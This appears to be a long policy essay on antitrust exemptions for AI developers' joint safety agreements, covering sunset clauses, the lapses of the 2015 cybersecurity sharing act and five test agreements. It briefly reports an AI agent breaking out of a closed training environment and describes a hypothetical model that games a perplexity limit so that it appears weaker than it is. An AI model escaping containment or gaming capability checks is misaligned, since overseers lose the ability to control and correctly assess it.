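> Alpha AI, Beta Labs and Gamma Systems have agreed to delay the release of their next general-purpose AI models because of a security risk covered by the Act. The delay began on 1 March 2027 and will end by 30 April 2027. It does not change existing services or prices. The companies have given their reasons to the Department of Justice, which has not approved the agreement. Customers and competitors may send comments to the Antitrust Division. A fuller account will follow by 1 March 2028.

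Without the sentence about approval, customers might take the notice as a government endorsement. The invitation to comment may bring in information the department lacks, such as an email from Beta's sales staff telling a customer that prices will rise in May. The notice would also help plaintiffs by establishing that the companies made an agreement, which is the hardest thing to prove in many antitrust cases, and some developers may refuse to sign for that reason. Congress could address that concern by limiting compliant companies' liability to actual damages while still requiring publication.

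### When the agreement is itself a clue

An adversary could learn something even from this notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He inferred that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If two leading AI developers announced that they had both restricted some research, a foreign intelligence service might guess that they had found something and start looking for it.

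Guesses can also quickly become accurate. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes how rumors about the December discoveries went from vague to specific within days. A notice in August could have started those rumors months before the government urged anyone to change their encryption.

Yet Flyorov's clue was the secrecy itself. A hidden pause also leaves traces, such as late releases and researchers who suddenly change subjects. This reply is only partly convincing, because the secret about cryptography did hold for months, according to VandeHei.

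Secret agreements to limit output draw the most suspicion under antitrust law. Customers can't tell whether three companies are delaying their models for fear of an epidemic or of lower prices. If customers know about the agreement, they can at least look for another supplier and question the companies' explanation. The NCRPA requires publicity in exchange for a modest limit on damages, while the Schiff-Banks bill would give much stronger protection to an agreement that customers might never hear about.

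Notices would also reveal less if they were routine. If developers regularly announced two-week delays to fix ordinary jailbreaks, one more notice wouldn't attract much attention. Some of the most sensitive cases don't require an agreement, because each developer can stop its own research.

In the few remaining cases, Congress could let the Attorney General postpone the public notice for 60 days, renewable once, after finding in writing that publication would expose an unfixed weakness. The FTC and the relevant committees would still learn of the agreement immediately. After 120 days, the companies would have to accept publication or end the agreement. An August agreement on code-breaking research would have reached that limit in December.

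## Setting an expiry date and the terms of renewal

A law that protects AI safety agreements can last for decades, even if a secrecy deadline ends an individual agreement sooner. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. The Schiff-Banks bill has no sunset clause, although its sponsors took much of the wording from the 2015 cybersecurity sharing act, which Congress set to expire after ten years.

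An expiry date mainly shifts the burden of persuading Congress from an exemption's critics to the companies that want to keep it. Critics of a permanent exemption have to win a repeal, and the repeal for health insurance came more than forty years after a presidential commission recommended it. When a temporary exemption runs out, the companies have to explain what they did with it. Another reason for an expiry date is that AI changes fast enough to make even a careful definition out of date. The bill's sponsors wrote their list of risks in July 2026. By December, two developers had found mathematical weaknesses in widely used encryption, and it isn't obvious that such a discovery counts as help with an offensive cyber weapon.

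Opponents of sunset clauses reply that companies won't build joint systems on legal protection that may expire. A shared database of jailbreaks needs contracts, secure servers and trained staff, and its members would have to consult their lawyers again as soon as the law lapsed. An expiry date also lets anyone who can block renewal demand something else in return, and the 2015 act has had both problems.

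### How the 2015 act ran out

According to Lawfare, Congress included an expiry date because of concern about the powers the act granted, mainly their effect on privacy. Later reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act. By 2025 the Trump administration, the main business groups and members of both parties wanted to renew it. The House Homeland Security Committee had voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, but the act lapsed.

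The obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment, unrelated to sharing threat information, to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul is mostly angry at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the act, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two. Paul canceled a meeting where Peters expected the committee to take up the renewal, and blocked Peters's attempts to pass a ten-year extension by a quick voice vote.

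Congress therefore kept the act alive by attaching short extensions to spending bills.

| Date | What happened | Protection for new sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 | The act takes effect | Until 30 September 2025 |
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires as the government shuts down | None for six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 | The bill that reopens the government extends it | Until 30 January 2026 |
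| 30 January 2026 | It expires again, during a partial shutdown | None for several days |
| 3 February 2026 | Another spending bill extends it | Until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extends it | Until 11 December 2026 |

The September bill prevented a third lapse by moving the expiry date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027, which would also extend the act for a fourth time, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Unless that bill or another becomes law by the end of 11 December, the protections will lapse again. A lapse would be poorly timed, because on 7 December the White House told regulators to find ways to get companies to share more threat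 information voluntarily, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators of the annual defense bill to include a renewal through 2035 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill has a ten-year extension. The prospects may be better next year, when Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is expected to replace Paul as chair, has cosponsored a ten-year renewal.

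Tews (2025), in *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, complained that the act "became a bargaining chip" in the shutdown negotiations. That is fair, but the worse failure was that the expiry date created uncertainty without producing the review that was supposed to justify it. The February extension made no substantive changes, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. After more than a year of argument, the act still doesn't specifically address AI.

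### What the lapse did to sharing

The evidence comes from a few people who run or promote information sharing. A month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said sharing between industry and the government was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*). Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organizations, saw almost no effect on sharing among its members. But he told Infosecurity Magazine that organizations had become less willing to share with the federal government (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*), which is hard to reconcile with Andersen's account.

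A year after the original expiry, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, another sharing group, still hadn't seen "too much change". Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That would fit an account that Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, gave at a conference in October 2025. Schwartz said that sharing groups used to spend months, and occasionally years, debating antitrust and privacy terms, but mostly settled them in days after 2015, according to Inside Cybersecurity. If the act's main benefit is to speed up new agreements, a six-week lapse would do little visible damage, because existing groups would carry on under terms they had already signed.

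Nobody seems to have counted the warnings that private companies sent one another before, during and after the lapse. Companies also had reason to think the protection would return, since senators introduced a bill in October 2025 to cover the gap retroactively. The lapse therefore tested a short interruption that most people expected to end, and it is weak evidence about a permanent expiry. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) raised the possibility that private exchanges of threat information "may collapse" without the act, and no such collapse occurred in those six weeks.

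This weakens the claim that a sunset clause would wreck cooperation on AI safety, but it also suggests that the exemption wasn't what kept most companies sharing. A coordinated pause would probably be more fragile than information sharing. If the exemption lapsed, engineers could keep sending warnings that were likely legal all along, but a lawyer could hardly approve a new pause when every subscriber might claim treble damages for it.

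### Other exemptions that ended

The television industry announced its first joint standards on violence only after two years of its three-year exemption had passed. When the exemption ended in December 1993, a reassuring letter from the Justice Department was enough to replace it because the guidelines were voluntary, but developers who had promised one another to hold back a model would need more than a letter.

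Universities kept their antitrust exemption for financial aid much longer. Congress enacted it in 1994 for about three years and renewed it in 1997, 2001, 2008 and 2015. It expired on 30 September 2022, the year former students sued, and the universities' group disbanded. The 2001 renewal required a study by the Government Accountability Office, which reported in 2006 that the exemption had not significantly affected what students paid or whether they enrolled. Congress then renewed the exemption twice more. But a study of prices could not show whether the universities had met the exemption's central condition, need-blind admission, which was the issue in the students' lawsuit.

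The European Union handled an expiry better. Its exemption for shipping consortia let container lines share ships and coordinate timetables, but not fix prices, if together they carried no more than 30 percent of a market. The exemption had a fixed term, which the European Commission extended in 2014 and 2020. In August 2022, well over a year before the next deadline, the Commission asked carriers, their customers and ports whether it was still useful. Carriers wanted to keep it for legal certainty, but many of their customers, who had just faced very high freight rates during the pandemic, opposed keeping it.

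In October 2023 the Commission announced that it would let the exemption expire on 25 April 2024. It had found that few consortia still qualified, that the exemption saved carriers little in compliance costs, and that it no longer helped small carriers work together to compete with large ones. After the expiry, carriers could still share ships, but they had to judge for themselves whether each arrangement met the general competition rules.

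This went smoothly partly because one agency both reviewed the evidence and made the decision, so no legislator could hold up the result over an unrelated issue. European carriers also risked less if they later misjudged what was legal, because they don't face treble damages. Congress can't easily copy these two conditions, but it can copy the early review and the six months' warning.

### Whether the Schiff-Banks bill should expire

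The sponsors could defend a permanent law on practical grounds. Congress can amend or repeal it at any time, so an expiry date gives Congress no new power. The dangers on the bill's list will still exist in four or ten years. AI companies also have more opponents in Congress than cybersecurity ever had, and Senator Josh Hawley has already ruled out supporting an exemption for them. If one committee chair could stall the renewal of a popular law for over a year, a chair with a real objection to this one could surely block its renewal.

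Some evidence also suggests that companies care about long-term protection. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes a November report by the Government Accountability Office, in which experts said uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to voluntarily share information about AI tools. The office listed long-term liability protection as one policy option.

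These points apply much more strongly to sharing information than to delaying models. Shared warning systems take years to build and do customers little harm. A pause needs no lasting system, since the companies agree to it, carry it out and resume work. The delay clause is also the part of the bill that has no track record, costs customers the most and would most attract a cartel. If Congress repeals neither clause for forty years, a mistake in the delay clause could cost customers billions, while one in the information clause might cost them very little.

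The two clauses should therefore have different terms, perhaps ten years for information and four for delays. The delay clause would then be more likely to lapse, because its supporters could no longer tie its renewal to that of the more popular information clause. That seems right for a power to restrict output. If sponsors insist on one date for the whole law, a four-year term is probably still better than no expiry date, provided that existing sharing groups get a generous period to wind down.

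### Ways to write the sunset

A fixed expiry date is the easiest design to understand, but drafters often choose a bad date. The 2015 act expired on 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year, when Congress regularly fights over funding, and this helped tie the act to the shutdown. An AI law could expire on 30 June instead. Drafters should also copy any definitions they want from the 2015 act into the new law rather than refer to them, because a lapse in that act could lead to disputes about what the AI law means.

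Congress can also limit how long each agreement is protected, as it did in the 2006 pandemic exemption, which protects an approved agreement for three years. Protection for a pause might last six months, with any extension requiring a new filing and new test results. This limits the damage from one bad pause but doesn't make anyone reconsider the law, so it works best alongside a fixed expiry date for the law itself.

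The exemption could also end when a specified event occurs, such as the adoption of federal rules on when developers must hold back a model. Companies would then no longer need to agree on those delays themselves. This would partly answer Andrew Ferguson's complaint that the companies want regulation and an exemption at once. The event would be hard to define, however. A rule requiring developers to publish safety reports would count as "AI regulation" but would not replace an agreed pause. The statute should require the Attorney General to publish a finding when binding rules cover a particular risk, and should end the exemption for delays over that risk 180 days later. It would still need a fixed expiry date in case the rules never came. Developers who wanted to keep the exemption might also lobby against the rules that would end it.

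A required study is the least burdensome option and, by itself, the least effective, because no statute can force a later Congress to read a report or hold a vote. Its value depends on the expiry date, which gives committees a reason to want the findings. The best combination is a fixed term for the law, with an early end if regulation replaces it, a short term for each pause, and a study delivered early enough for Congress to act on it before the law expires.

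### Keeping past conduct protected

Companies will hesitate to use a temporary exemption if a customer can wait for it to expire and then sue over what they did while it was in force. The 2015 act prevents this. Under the U.S. Code, its provisions "shall continue in effect" for any authorized action taken before the expiry date, and for information obtained through such an action. If a bank warned another bank on 29 September 2025 about a break-in, it could still rely on the exemption if sued three years later, and the confidentiality rules would still cover anything it had told the government.

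Drafters should include this clause rather than rely on courts to supply it. A general federal statute preserves penalties and liabilities when a temporary law expires, but it doesn't mention defenses.

The February 2026 extension of CISA 2015 may protect warnings sent while the act had lapsed. The law firm Wiley reads the extension as retroactive to 30 September 2025 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Wiley Connect). The act's wording supports this, since the act is effective for a single period that began in December 2015, and moving the end of that period closes the gap. But an engineer deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning couldn't have counted on a later extension to cover it.

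The 2015 clause also works better for a warning, which happens on one day, than for a pause, which may last months. If three developers began a six-month pause three months before the law expired, the clause would protect the first half but probably not the second. They would have to end the pause early, whether or not the model was safe. An AI statute should protect a pause that has already begun until its stated end date or three months after the law expires, whichever comes first, and should not protect any extension. Without the three-month limit, companies could agree to a two-year pause in the law's last week and stay protected throughout.

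The duties should survive along with the protection. Companies would still have to keep their records and later publish an account of their reasons, and the Attorney General could still go to court to stop a pause that was making things worse.

### What to count from the first day

Inspectors general had to report to Congress on the 2015 act every two years, but the figures they could collect were of little use for judging the exemption. For example, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, reports that threat indicators shared through the department's automated system rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. One company that had joined in March 2024 supplied 89 percent of those in the collection open to all participants. The number of participants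 outside the federal government had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87. When the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views of the system, ten replied.

An AI law can avoid the low response rate by making an annual return a condition of protection for standing groups and for companies that join a pause. A lone researcher who calls a rival about a jailbreak shouldn't lose protection over a missing form. The returns should cover:

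- how many warnings each company sent and received, by type of risk, with the largest contributor shown separately
- how long each warning took to send after the discovery, and whether the recipient fixed anything because of it
- how often lawyers delayed or stopped a proposed exchange, and why
- which developers asked to join a sharing group and were refused
- for each pause, the planned and actual length, and the test results before and after
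- prices, usage limits, subscriber numbers and spending on training before, during and after each pause

Companies should also supply the same figures, where they have them, for the year before the law took effect. Otherwise a reviewer in year three will have the same problem as the economists who studied the NCRPA, who had no figures from before the act took effect.

There may be only two or three pauses in four years, too few for much statistical work even with good data, so the reviewers would have to study each one closely. They could check whether the companies fixed the danger they named, whether outsiders released something equally dangerous in the meantime, and whether prices rose. If there were no pauses, the reviewers should ask developers whether they had considered one and what stopped them. An unused exemption may be unnecessary, its conditions may be too strict, or no emergency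 may have called for it yet.

### A four-year timeline

The law could, for example, take effect on 1 July 2027. The Federal Trade Commission would study its effects on competition, as the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended for exemptions generally, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would study its effects on safety.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Protection begins |
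| 30 September 2027 | Companies file figures for the year before the law |
| 1 July 2028 | First annual returns are due |
| 1 July 2029 | Year three begins; reviewers start work and invite comments from customers and startups |
| 31 March 2030 | The review reaches Congress and the public, with the dangerous technical details removed |
| 1 July 2030 | The Justice Department publishes a plan for what happens if the law expires |
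| 3 January 2031 | A new Congress begins, and sponsors must reintroduce any renewal bill that has not passed |
| 30 June 2031 | The law expires unless Congress has renewed it; no new pause qualifies |
| 30 September 2031 | Protection ends for pauses that were already under way |
| 30 June 2032 | Protection ends for warnings within sharing groups that existed at expiry |

Congress would have fifteen months between the review and the expiry date, spanning two Congresses, so the same committee chair would not necessarily control the whole period. A plan is due in July 2030 because the cybersecurity agency still had no final plan for its automated system four days before the 2015 act expired. The extra year for existing sharing groups would easily have covered both of that act's lapses.

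If three developers began a four-month pause on 1 May 2031, it would stay protected until it ended on 31 August, even if Congress had let the law expire in June. If they decided in August that they needed two more months, they would have to let the agreement end and each decide separately whether to keep pausing, or extend it together and take the ordinary risk of an antitrust suit.

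## Testing a draft on five agreements

A sponsor can find many of a draft's faults before Congress votes by applying it to agreements that companies might make. The five agreements below range from one that Congress should want to protect to one that it clearly shouldn't. This section applies four sets of rules to each: current law, the NCRPA with Felstead's exception for time-limited pauses, the Schiff-Banks bill as introduced, and a certificate system.

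The certificate system in this test combines features of several laws. The Attorney General has 15 business days to decide on an application, or 25 in a hard case, and can certify only restrictions that are reasonably necessary and don't set prices. Companies get six weeks of temporary protection from the day they apply. After that, customers can sue over a certified agreement only for actual damages or a court order, and they have to overcome a presumption that the agreement is legal. The Attorney General can certify each pause for at most six months, and the power to certify pauses expires after four years.

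### Sharing data about distillers

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum agree to exchange the account details, network addresses and hashed prompts of suspected distillers. Each company decides for itself whether to close an account. They have good reason to act early, because distillation copies a model's abilities but not the filters its developer runs outside the model. Just Security points out that if the distiller releases an open-weight model, anyone can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

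This exchange is probably legal now. The companies could start without filing anything, though in practice they would wait for their lawyers to review it, which could take weeks. A plaintiff would have to prove harm to competition. The most likely plaintiff would be a startup that lost its account by mistake.

The amended NCRPA hardly helps, since Felstead's exception applies to pauses. The companies would have to sign a contract, notify the government within 90 days and persuade a court that account records are research information. If they succeeded, they would owe only actual damages.

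The Schiff-Banks bill does better because it requires no filing for an exchange of information, though companies that are sued must prove their good faith and security purpose. The bill also requires a link to the Chinese state, which developers might struggle to prove in a case like Moonshot AI's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has said that the Chinese company distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

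However, the U.S. Senate text covers the "potential" for such copying, and "identifying" and "investigating" a risk are both valid purposes. So developers who don't yet know who is behind a thousand suspicious accounts can probably share data to find out. If the accounts turned out to belong to a company with no proven link to the state, the developers would have to rely on another covered risk, such as help with offensive cyber weapons.

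The bill also doesn't change privacy law, and account records contain personal information. Lawyers could approve a list of permitted data in advance, so engineers wouldn't need legal advice on every exchange.

A single certificate could cover all the group's future exchanges, and temporary protection would let members start sharing on the day they applied. But a startup outside the group that noticed a distiller on a Saturday wouldn't be covered if it warned other companies right away. A certificate law should exempt this kind of sharing without an application.

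### Holding a model for 90 days of government testing

The June 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government test new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Three developers promise one another that they will allow 90 days. Each could allow the first 30 days without an agreement, so the antitrust question mainly concerns the other 60.

Under current law, the developers wouldn't have to file anything, but a court could treat their promise to delay as an output restriction. Customers could sue for treble damages, and after *Socony* the developers couldn't defend themselves by saying that federal officials welcomed the delay. They could argue that testing produces a better model, and this argument is more plausible for a 60-day delay than for a year-long one. A cautious lawyer would still probably advise against signing.

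Felstead's amendment requires a specific safety trigger, such as an unexpected capability, and a routine testing period doesn't have one. Even if the agreement qualified, the NCRPA would give the developers 90 days to notify the government and the government another 30 to publish the notice. Customers might not learn of the delay until a month after it ended.

Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the delay could begin as soon as the developers sent their notice. The notice must name a specific risk, though, and testing is partly meant to find out which risks exist. The information clause covers identifying risks, but the delay clause mentions only "reducing" them. The developers could name biological weapons and loss of control, then argue that testing reduces both risks because it leads to fixes. A court would probably agree, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "identifying" to the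 delay clause.

Under the certificate system, the Attorney General would ask why 30 days weren't enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the obvious adviser, but it might be asking for more time to do its own tests, so its opinion would need some checking.

A milder solution may be for the government to evaluate models earlier in development, which Just Security suggests companies might reasonably want. If testers received a nearly finished version 60 days early, they could have 90 days in total without making customers wait longer than under the order. They would still have to repeat some tests on the final version. The Attorney General could require this arrangement in the certificate.

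### Pausing when a shared auditor reports a failure

In January, three developers each sign a contract with the same auditor, who will run 20 tests for dangerous capabilities. If any model fails, all three developers will stop work on similar models for up to four months. One model fails in June.

Developers may soon find this easier to arrange. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. A developer can admit evaluators on its own without an exemption, but it may need one if it promises to stop whenever evaluators find a problem at a competitor.

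The antitrust risk under current law is considerable, though separate contracts and objective tests give the developers some chance of being judged under the rule of reason. The amended NCRPA would guarantee that standard, because this pause has a clear trigger and a time limit. The developers would file within 90 days of signing, and customers could recover only actual damages. But a plaintiff who proved harm to competition might still win, since *Professional Engineers* would limit the developers' safety defense.

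The Schiff-Banks bill doesn't make clear whether a contract is protected before the developers send a notice. In January, the developers don't know which test a model will fail. Once a model fails in June, they can name the risk, send the notice within an hour and stop work. But if a customer sued in April, the developers would have a signed contract and no notice. The sponsors could allow a standing notice in January that lists all 20 tests, followed by a short update when a model fails.

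Each developer would also have to prove its own purpose. That may be harder for the two whose models passed, because they would have to explain why their models were similar enough to justify stopping.

Certificates suit this agreement best, because officials can study the tests in January, when nobody is in a hurry. The six-month limit should start with the pause. If it started when the Attorney General approved the agreement, protection could run out in July, only weeks after the failed test. The contracts should also end when the law expires. Otherwise the developers might be contractually required to begin a pause the day after their protection ended.

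### Accepting a ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

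Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment. OpenAI could pause alone without an antitrust exemption, but a shared ceiling is an agreement among rivals about how good their products may become.

#### The proposed measure

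OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it earlier in November. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

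A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Assuming natural logarithms, a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. Pachocki proposes that developers not cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that check the reasoning a model writes out.

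Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

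The omission is large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. It also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Developers could also use the time to find better training methods.

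#### Whether the ceiling is specific enough

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A notice under the Schiff-Banks bill would need at least a numerical limit and a way to measure it.

The number also has to be comparable across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two equally good models process the same text, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.70, while the other splits it into 1,820 and scores 0.50. A rule that stops models scoring below 0.68 would stop only the second. Scoring both models per word would solve this, and OpenAI researchers quickly replied that adjusting the measure wasn't hard.

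Cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Any text containing a Z would give it infinite perplexity, so the model would appear weak enough to comply with the limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the company's training data and algorithms. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

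The developers would also have to prove their purpose. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that society must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". The bill covers loss of control over an AI system, but not individual agency or freedom in general. The developers would do better to base their notice on the narrower claim that people can no longer monitor the models. Even then, the Attorney General could use Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning as evidence that the ceiling increased the overall risk.

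The biggest problem is deciding when the ceiling ends. "A successor" to today's monitoring tools could mean a modest improvement or a scientific breakthrough. Companies that profited from the ceiling could keep deciding that no new tool qualified, and the bill would allow the ceiling to continue indefinitely. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

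Current law would probably condemn a formal agreement of this kind. Felstead's amendment would exclude it because it has no time limit, and the Attorney General should refuse a certificate for the same reason. The ceiling might qualify under either system if it specified a number, used an outside auditor and expired after six months, but the developers could still lose in court under the NCRPA.

The companies may not have agreed to anything yet. Pachocki wants them to develop norms "jointly", while Kaplan describes a plan they could adopt "individually". Kaplan's wording is safer under Section 1, but a court could still find an agreement if each company adopted the limit because the others did.

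Publishing the scores also carries some risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But a public post is easier to defend than a private exchange because customers and startups can read it.

### Ending free access

Three developers, each with 100 million free users, agree to close all free accounts. They explain that distillers open these accounts in bulk. If 2 percent of the free users start paying $20 a month, each developer earns an extra $40 million a month.

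The agreement to end free accounts would almost certainly be illegal under current law, even though distillers may well use them. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free short-term credit. The Supreme Court held this illegal per se, because ending free credit was equivalent to ending a discount. An agreement to stop offering a free service is at least as close to price fixing. The amended NCRPA wouldn't help the developers, since the agreement isn't a time-limited pause and nothing specific triggered it.

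The Schiff-Banks bill gives the developers a better chance of exemption than it should. Closing accounts limits the "use" of AI, and the bill's ban on price fixing doesn't apply to the delay clause. The developers could send a notice about Chinese distillation and close the accounts the same day, without discussing what each would charge for a subscription. If customers sued, the case would probably depend on the developers' purpose. If the executives' emails included a forecast of the extra revenue, the developers could lose the exemption, and they could then owe treble damages.

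But suppose the emails mention only distillation, and the executives sincerely believed in the danger. A jury might accept their defense, even though checking the identity of suspicious users would have harmed customers much less. The Attorney General could then stop the agreement only by showing that it increased security risks, and it probably wouldn't increase them. The bill needs a ban on price agreements in its delay clause and a requirement that restrictions be reasonably necessary.

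The Attorney General should refuse a certificate. But the developers would have temporary protection while they waited for a decision, and could together collect $120 million in the first month. Temporary protection should therefore not cover agreements that change what existing customers pay. It should also be void from the start if the application was misleading.

### Results

A question mark in the table means that the judgment is uncertain.

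| | Current law | Amended NCRPA | Schiff-Banks bill | Certificate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | None | Notice to both agencies within 90 days of signing, to limit damages | None for sharing data; notice to the Antitrust Division before a restriction | Application to the Attorney General |
| Days before it may start | 0 | 0 | 0 once any required notice is in | 0 with temporary protection; otherwise 15 to 25 business days |
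| Who must prove what | Plaintiffs prove an agreement and, unless the per se rule applies, harm to competition | Plaintiffs prove an agreement and harm to competition, if it qualifies | Plaintiffs prove a violation; companies prove good faith and a security purpose | Companies show the Attorney General that the restriction is necessary; plaintiffs must then rebut the presumption |
| Who can still sue | Customers, competitors and states, for treble damages; federal agencies | The same, but for actual damages if the companies filed in time | The same as now, but the defense defeats their claims; the Attorney General can still stop conduct that increases risk | Anyone injured, for actual damages or a court order |
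| Sharing data about distillers | Probably legal, after legal review | Little extra protection (?) | Protected, if the companies can show a covered risk | Protected for members |
| 90 days of testing | Risky (?) | Probably outside, without a trigger (?) | Probably protected (?) | Probably certified, perhaps with earlier testing (?) |
| Pause after a failed audit | Risky (?) | Inside, but the companies could lose (?) | Protected after notice; unclear before (?) | Certified in advance if the tests are sound |
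| Capability ceiling | Probably illegal | Outside without a time limit | Unclear, even with a number (?) | Refused without a number and an end date |
| Ending free access | Illegal | Illegal | Should fail, but might pass (?) | Refused, but briefly protected unless the law prevents it |

### Signs that a draft is failing

- The agreement to end free access passes, or the companies keep what they earned from it before an official refused.
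- Engineers still need weeks of legal review before they can share data about a distiller.
- Nobody outside the companies can tell when a restriction ends or what would end it.
- Companies must name a specific danger before they can agree to test for one.
- Two honest companies could measure the same limit and get different answers.
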